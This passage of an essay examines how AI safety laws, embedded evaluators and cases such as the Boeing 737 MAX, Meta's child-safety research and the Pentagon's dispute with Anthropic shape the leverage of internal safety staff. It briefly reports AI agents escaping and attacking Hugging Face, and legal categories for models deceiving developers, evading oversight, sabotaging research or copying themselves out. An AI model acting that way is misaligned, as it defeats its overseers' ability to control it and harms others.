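Critics say that this falls well short of what an employee can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (quoted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' copy of an NPR story). OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such programmes yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the groups over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but said that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI had left out the pledge and cited the White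 House Accord, an agreement that AI companies signed in September.

The rules about talking to outside assessors may matter most to safety staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. At OpenAI, if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the two can't discuss anything of substance until the company is involved. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek a statement from the company about things they learn informally. But an employee who is afraid of their manager would probably want to talk to the assessors before the company knows.

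## Laws that hold AI developers to their safety plans

Anthropic and OpenAI set the terms for their embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's leaders could rewrite the company's safety policy when they stopped believing in part of it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the large developers of the most advanced models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state can fine a developer that departs from its own framework.

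### The company's own words

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies if so, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects a model's weights from theft. The developer decides what the framework says on each subject. For example, a company must describe its approach to outside assessment, but no clause requires it to give assessors three weeks with a model.

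An internal safety advocate therefore has most to gain when the company drafts its framework or reviews it, which it must do at least once a year. At the invented company, the security lead could propose a sentence promising that an outside team will test every new model for three weeks before release. The head of product may accept it because no launch is at stake that week. When the next launch approaches, the lead can take the sentence to the company's lawyers, as with the bank's clause, but no customer has to ask for the test.

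The head of product can still try to get the sentence requiring the test removed from the framework. SB 53 gives the company 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework with a justification, so the company could perhaps drop the test, launch the next day and explain itself four weeks later. But somebody would have to write that justification, and it would be awkward to say publicly that the company dropped the test to avoid delaying a launch.

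The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own framework could apparently still be fined, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

Some people clearly expect staff to use the law in this way. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR published for employees of AI developers, explains that the commitments in a framework are legally binding and sets out what each rule requires. The guide doesn't show whether any employee has used it in an argument with a manager.

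### What each law offers an advocate

New York and Illinois have since copied much of SB 53. New York's governor signed an amended version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The details of SB 315 given here come from the version the state Senate passed.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice describes how they can do so. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the act.

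| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | As in California | Must also reflect the code's own measures |
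| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state, normally every three months | As in California | As in California | Covered by the framework and by incident reports |
| Independent checks | Framework describes the use of third parties | As in California | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators for most new models |
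| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's framework rule is more useful to an advocate than California's because it requires a detailed account of how a company handles testing, while California requires only a description of how the company approaches it. A lawyer might accept "we involve outside experts where appropriate" under California's wording, but it is hardly a detailed account. New York also gives an office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules. The department has been a leading regulator of cybersecurity for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls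 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the office issues detailed rules, company lawyers will have less freedom to decide what a vague phrase means.

New York's incident deadline is also harder to put off. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, while New York's 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A manager therefore gains less by postponing the internal investigation, and a researcher's dated message setting out the facts might start the 72-hour period.

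Illinois also requires a yearly audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies as the main difference from the other two states. The auditor and the developer can't hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who implement the rules. A head of safety who has no real authority could raise this with the auditor. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. But the auditor mostly checks whether a company has done what it promised, so a company that promised little should pass easily.

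California's governor also signed two laws in September 2026 that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Unlike the state laws, the European code gives advocates a set of expectations that the company didn't write. Signatories have to bring in independent evaluators unless a new model is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access, a week more than the security lead wanted. It also requires signatories to protect the independence of their risk staff and give them appropriate resources, which advocates could cite in a budget meeting. A signatory's security plan must at least aim to stop non-state attackers, such as criminals, and insider threats, including a model that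 tries to copy itself out of the company.

Even so, the lawyers have a lot of room to decide what "appropriate" and "adequate" mean. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that signatories also define their own risk levels and decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

By December 2026 only the Californian and European rules applied, and the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months. No fine under SB 53 had attracted public attention. It is unclear whether the California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on SB 53.

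Outsiders would find it hard to tell how well the law is working. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the first yearly report with anonymised information about incidents isn't due until 2027. An advocate warning a head of product about penalties can't yet name a competitor that had to pay one.

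In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which showed how narrow SB 53 is. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

The law's definitions help explain the gap. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from stolen or altered model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

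Someone at OpenAI could have argued that the escape was an incident of this last kind. The law exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but this one tested hacking ability, so the exemption might not have applied. They would still have had to persuade the lawyers that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An OpenAI employee who thinks the company should already be doing more than SB 53 requires can cite the request. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona,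 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

The state laws might not last. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the New York and California laws could both be targets. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it. A head of product who expects the laws not to last has a reason to put off expensive changes.

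However, the three states' laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. A developer would save little by persuading just one state to repeal its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

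### Models that never leave the company

The rules on internal use are a good example of how a legal text turns into company documents. A developer may use a powerful model for its own work without selling it. Kwon and Casper explain that such models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to sensitive systems. For example, staff may use a version that complies with any request, or let a model change experimental code and start training runs. Customers and outside researchers never see these models, so they can't report problems.

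SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

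An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal models public. Amendments replaced this with confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Advocates lose some influence as a result, because managers worry less about a document that no journalist will read. The summaries may also be more honest, since their writers have less reason to fear bad publicity.

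Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in what remains. The law doesn't define "extensively", so a company can treat a model as an experiment long after its engineers have come to depend on it. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and then changes it a little every day through February. By March the system may have very different abilities, although no single change was large enough to count under the company's own criteria. The next summary will eventually cover the system, but the state doesn't receive the underlying test data and has no independent way to check the summary.

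They see a similar problem in Europe. They think the AI Act probably covers most internal use, but a developer does not have to send the regulator its detailed report on a model until it puts the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the regulator mainly sees the company's general framework.

Developers' published documents have changed in ways that fit these rules. Before releasing models that reached certain thresholds, Google DeepMind was already preparing *safety cases*, which are detailed arguments that it had reduced a model's risks to a manageable level. In September 2025 it extended this practice to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53. The framework covers sabotage by AI systems and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. In February 2026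 Anthropic published its Risk Reports, which also deal with models that automate its research.

DeepMind's change shows why the dates prove little about cause. It came on 22 September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53. DeepMind may have been preparing for the law, since the bill was already public, or for the European code, which had been published in July. It may also have acted because its models were improving and its researchers were worried.

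The documents also don't name the employees who asked for a change or the managers who resisted it. Karnofsky's account makes Anthropic a partial exception, but he began pushing for a new policy seven months before SB 53 became law and gave reasons other than the law.

### The incentive to promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer promises, or vaguer ones. How strong the reason is depends on the fine and on what the promise would cost to keep. In a simple model, a precise promise is worth making if

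$$\text{value of the promise} > \text{chance of wanting to break it} \times \text{the smaller of (cost of keeping it, expected fine)}$$

The right-hand side uses the smaller amount because, when the promise becomes inconvenient, the company will either keep it or risk the fine, whichever is cheaper. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. The customer trust gained from a precise promise is worth 2 to the company. There is a 30 per cent chance that the company will want to break the promise, and a 50 per cent chance that it will be fined if it breaks it.

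| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Fine | Expected cost of promising | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of outside tests | 3 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Promises, and breaks the promise if it becomes inconvenient |
| Three weeks of outside tests | 3 | 600 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | Promises and keeps the promise |
| A two-year pause | 800 | 600 | 0.3 × 300 = 90 | Writes something vaguer |

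On these figures, a fine of $1 million gives a company little reason to write its safety plan vaguely, but also little reason to follow it. A fine as large as Europe's makes a promise to test credible, but also leads the company to leave out a promise to pause. Real companies also worry about bad publicity and lawsuits from investors, so California's law may do more than its fine suggests, both to make companies keep their promises and to encourage vague ones.

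Anthropic's documents partly fit this pattern. Its 2026 policy kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped the promise that implied a pause. When the company published its SB 53 compliance framework, it also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could differ from regulatory requirements. Its ambitions are now in a separate document from its legal commitments. An employee who cites the voluntary policy may be told that nobody can be fined for departing from it.

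That answer might be wrong, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policy fits that definition quite well. The ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk could also apply to the policy. But an advocate would rather not have to win this argument before discussing the safety measure.

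A company may have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, such as wanting to experiment with ideas it isn't sure it can carry out. It would be a pity if the law discouraged such experiments. Karnofsky's reasons for dropping the promise to pause also had more to do with whether Anthropic could keep it than with Californian fines. The documents are consistent with developers promising less because of the law, but they don't prove it.

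In February 2026, OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, led to a public dispute over this kind of wording. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety framework. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release had violated SB 53. It argued that the framework required any model with High cyber capability to have safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

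OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to act on its own for long periods, and that its tests hadn't shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it would clarify it. Critics responded that the wording was clear.

OpenAI's reading may be sensible as safety policy, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to cause harm. But a company weakens its own rule for anyone who wants to cite it later if it settles a dispute by announcing what the rule meant and then rewrites it. A member of OpenAI's safety staff who read the framework as the Midas Project did would have needed the company's lawyers to agree before the release. The allegation that OpenAI broke the law is unproven, but it shows that an outside group can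 turn a sentence in a framework into a legal accusation within a week. A company that has faced such an accusation may well write its next framework more cautiously.

An advocate can try to limit this by asking for promises that take little effort to keep and are easy to check. "We will give an outside team at least 15 working days with each new model" is much harder to reinterpret than "we will apply safeguards appropriate to the model's capabilities". The lawyers may object to the number, but the company can plan around it, and everyone will know whether the team got its 15 days.

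### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Researchers asked people in these jobs about outside pressure years before any of these laws existed. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. They found that most organisations acted on responsible AI only when outside forces such as the media or regulators pushed them. The practitioners wanted their employers to look for problems before anyone complained.

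*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why staff needed that pressure. It draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. They struggled to get attention in organisations that focused on product launches and rewarded whatever they could measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and those who raised concerns took personal risks. A legal duty could help with some of this. A published framework remains in place after a reorganisation, and a reporting deadline gives managers a date to meet besides the launch date. The duty does less to reduce the personal risk for someone who has to tell an impatient manager that the company is about to miss the deadline.

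For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 practitioners about what had led companies to take responsible AI more seriously. Their answers varied and sometimes contradicted each other. Regulation was one of several motives, and the researchers found no strategy that was sure to work. This is roughly what we would expect if a law helps mainly where someone inside the company is ready to use it.

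Among the more recent studies, the review by Deng and colleagues also found that staff used regulation to win support. *Organization Matters* quoted someone whose company aimed to be the "second least" compliant. If every developer wanted to be just ahead of the worst, a law that raised the minimum would make all of them improve, but it would do little to help an advocate who asked for more than the minimum.

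These interviews barely cover the new laws, since even the search by Deng and colleagues ended before California's governor signed SB 53. The three older studies also dealt mostly with people who worked on fairness, transparency and similar issues, often at companies that use AI rather than build the most advanced models. In 2021, a fairness specialist could usually cite only a law that might be coming. Someone who assesses biological risks at a large developer today can cite a commitment on the company's website and the fine for breaking it, but may also have to deal with a lawyer who helped make that commitment vague.

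## When requirements work against safety staff

A vague safety framework gives safety staff little to cite. Some outside requirements are worse for safety staff than none, because they give the head of product a new reason to refuse reforms.

### Boeing's promise to Southwest Airlines

In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract to sell Southwest Airlines the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft that Southwest's pilots already flew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, could require those pilots to train in a simulator before switching to the MAX. If it did, Boeing would have to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest, according to a congressional report quoted by AirInsight. CBS News reports that the total could have reached $400 million.

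Southwest probably had an ordinary reason for wanting the clause: simulator sessions are expensive and take pilots away from flying. The clause didn't forbid the sessions, but it meant Boeing could lose money by telling the FAA anything that might lead the agency to require them. Suppose that disclosing a new feature raised the chance of a simulator requirement by five percentage points. The disclosure would cost Boeing an average of $20 million (0.05 × $400 million). An engineer who wants to tell the FAA more can rarely put a dollar figure on the benefit to compare with that cost.

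The MAX had such a feature, software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot and relied on a single sensor. In 2016 an engineer who had watched a pilot struggle for control in a simulator asked about repeated MCAS activations, and another employee questioned the use of only one sensor. The congressional investigators found that Boeing had dismissed such questions or failed to look into them thoroughly. They also concluded that Boeing avoided presenting MCAS as a new function because this could bring more scrutiny and a simulator requirement. Hours after a redesign of MCAS won approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to the software from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed.

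Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a failed sensor had set off MCAS.

The contract was only partly to blame. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for the whole aircraft, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* lists "Level B" training, which needs no simulator, as a design objective. Avoiding a simulator course made the MAX cheaper for every airline, and Courthouse News notes that Boeing was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Boeing would probably have resisted a simulator requirement even without the Southwest clause. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and its summary blames engineers' faulty assumptions, secretive managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen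 Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

An AI company could easily sign a similar contract. Suppose the sales department at the invented company promises a second customer a discount of $200,000 for every day that the next model is late. If outside testing delayed the model by three weeks, the company would lose 21 × $200,000 = $4.2 million in discounts alone. A security lead who sees the draft could ask for an exception for delays caused by safety tests, but the customer has little reason to agree to one after both sides have signed.

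### What former Meta researchers said about its lawyers

On 9 September 2025, two former Meta researchers testified to a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025) is the official record of the hearing. One of the researchers, Jason Sattizahn, had worked at Meta for six years before leaving in 2024. The other, Cayce Savage, had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she described her job as listening to users and speaking up for them, which makes her an internal safety advocate in the sense used here.

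Savage said Meta had explicitly told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. Sattizahn testified that his research had revealed emotional and psychological damage, particularly to women whom other users had sexually solicited or molested. In testimony quoted by Fox News, he said Meta then demanded that he stop collecting such data. He also said his supervisor had ordered a recording of a teenager's account deleted, and that the final report left out the specific allegations.

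In a statement to Congress, he and other researchers accused Meta's lawyers of trying to "establish plausible deniability". Meta denied the allegations. A spokesperson said they were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", according to PBS News' *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*.

An order to delete a recording can be innocent, because privacy law sometimes requires companies to delete information they collected from young children without a parent's consent. Privacy law is a less plausible reason for an instruction not to study harm at all.

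A company's lawyers have a reason to discourage such research, even if nobody at the company wants children to suffer. If victims sue, an internal report may help them prove that the company knew about the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a feature harms children. If the company never studies it, victims will win $30 million over the years. If the company studies and repairs it, fewer children will be harmed, but the company will spend $45 million, because the repair costs $20 million and existing victims win $25 million with the report supporting their claims.

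| Legal rule | Cost if the company doesn't look | Cost if it looks and repairs | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 30 | 20 + 25 = 45 | Don't look |
| Courts can't use the research if the company repairs the fault promptly | 30 | 20 + 5 = 25 | Look |
| Extra damages of 20 for failing to look | 30 + 20 = 50 | 20 + 25 = 45 | Look |

Legal protection for research makes it cheaper for the company to investigate, but in this example it also takes 20 from children who have already suffered. A narrower rule could protect the researchers' analysis while letting courts see the underlying facts, such as complaints and interview recordings. Victims would keep more of their evidence, but the rule would reassure the company's lawyers less.

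A duty to investigate would not take evidence away from victims, and it would have given someone in Savage's position a rule to cite. However, a company could meet the duty by asking only harmless questions, such as how much children enjoy virtual reality, and never asking whether an adult has approached them. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify which harms to study or let someone outside the company choose the questions.

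After the hearing, Senator Chris Coons called for transparency and accountability laws (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws*, 2025). Senator Josh Hawley wanted families to be able to sue. More lawsuits would make it more expensive not to look, but they would also make an incriminating report more dangerous. If all the claims in the first row doubled, not looking would cost the company 60 and looking would cost it 70. Looking would become the less expensive choice only if the claims were more than four times as large as in that row.

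On 17 September a bipartisan group of senators demanded Meta's internal research on the safety of its youngest users, along with its procedures for reviewing research proposals, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The procedures may matter more than the research because they could show whether lawyers were able to stop a study before it started, which would leave no findings to hand over.

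### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In the invented case, a customer helped the security lead by asking for more testing. But in 2026 the US Department of Defense, a much more powerful customer, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its Claude models.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the department used the model.

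In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each limit. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but said that current AI wasn't reliable enough to control them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent such surveillance.

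Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers, who would never have a veto over it. Officials later argued that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations and might disable or alter Claude during one. The first claim was based on a meeting where, according to an official, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a limit. Anthropic said it could not access or change a model after delivering it, and the government offered no evidence that it could.

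The department's argument about democratic accountability is stronger than its claims about sabotage. Voters can remove a government that misuses military technology, but they can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, and Congress can change surveillance law if it is out of date. But a supplier can reasonably decline to sell its product for a use it believes is unsafe, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The California judge agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier, and much of the legal dispute is about the government's other actions.

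Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If the company refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused, and called the threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official negotiating with Amodei wrote to him that "we are very close here".

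Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August the California judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly all claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and that the company didn't fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The second law covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions",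 as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work, but doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the rehearing.

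Anthropic's chief executive defended the limits himself, but the case may make it harder for safety staff at other developers to win arguments with their own leaders. A head of product there can now say that Anthropic lost its defence business over two restrictions, and that a court has treated training a model to refuse tasks as a supply chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google seem to have understood the stakes. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a group of them who filed in support of Anthropic in a personal capacity. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

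### When the legal minimum becomes the maximum

A rule can also help opponents of a safety measure even when everyone involved wants the rule to improve safety. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated Boeing, complaining that the company and the FAA had both found the MAX's certification "compliant", but "it was compliant and people died". KTVQ reports that one warning appeared in six internal Boeing documents over several years. Boeing never told the FAA or its customers about the warning, and the FAA's rules didn't require it to.

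Without a rule, a manager can't be sure how much testing will look reasonable after an accident, and may order extra to be safe. A law that requires two days of testing removes this doubt. The head of product can describe two days as the amount the experts chose and treat a third day as a luxury. The company's lawyers may add that if the company promises to do more, it could break that promise. The security lead still has the same reasons for wanting three weeks, but now has to explain why the legislature's requirement is too low.

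Suppose that four of ten companies test each new model for five days and the other six don't test at all. A law then requires two days, and every company does exactly that. The total is 20 days both before and after the law. The law has made people safer if the main danger comes from the six companies that didn't test, but it may have made things worse if the other four build the most powerful models.

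Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically how a weak rule can reduce safety even when every company obeys it. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company adapts it for a particular industry. Each decides how much to spend on safety and on performance, and they share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

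A minimum safety level that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe. Suppose that without any rule the first company brings the system to a safety level of 6, and the second raises it to 10 (invented figures). If a rule requires the second company to reach at least 9, the first can stop at 3, knowing that the second must make up the difference to sell the product. The final level is then 9 instead of 10.

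Laufer and colleagues find that this happens only when the minimum is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. It can't happen if the rule applies only to the first company. Suitable minimums for the two companies can even leave both better off, because each can invest in safety without worrying that the other will take advantage.

The model describes two companies rather than two departments and contains no data on real companies, but something similar could happen inside an AI developer. If a compliance team has to bring every model up to the legal standard before release, the researchers who train the models may leave more of the safety work to that team. Faults that would have been easy to prevent during training might then reach people who can only add filters afterwards.

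An internal safety advocate can make a low legal minimum less harmful by continuing to argue for the measure on its merits after the law passes. It also helps if compliance isn't a complete defence in court, because a company that could still owe damages after an accident has a reason to ask whether two days of testing were enough.

### When compliance takes up the safety team's time

Companies often ask the people who understand the risks to write the reports that a requirement demands. Suppose a company has eight people working on safety, and new laws create enough paperwork to occupy two of them. If the company hires nobody, six people are left to examine its models, but if the security lead can use the laws to hire three more, there are nine. The same requirement can therefore reduce or increase the team's useful work, depending on who wins the argument about the budget.

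As described earlier, new employment laws led American employers to open more personnel and safety offices, but many of the privacy workers Waldman observed spent their time on paperwork that barely affected the products.

Paperwork can be worth a safety researcher's time. Someone who has to report an incident within 72 hours must find out what happened, and may discover a fault that nobody would otherwise have looked for. Repeating last quarter's summary with a new date uncovers no such faults. The security lead could give the legal department any task that doesn't require someone to examine the model.

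A requirement can also draw people away from dangers it doesn't cover, as Karnofsky feared Anthropic's focus on model theft had done. Anthropic could revise its own policy, but if a law targets the wrong danger, the safety team may have to keep working on that danger until the legislature changes the law.

Diversion is hard to detect from outside, because a company's records show the reports its staff completed but not the tests they had no time to run. Safety staff could keep a simple record of their hours and of the work they postponed. This would help them ask for more people and show lawmakers which reports are worth the time.
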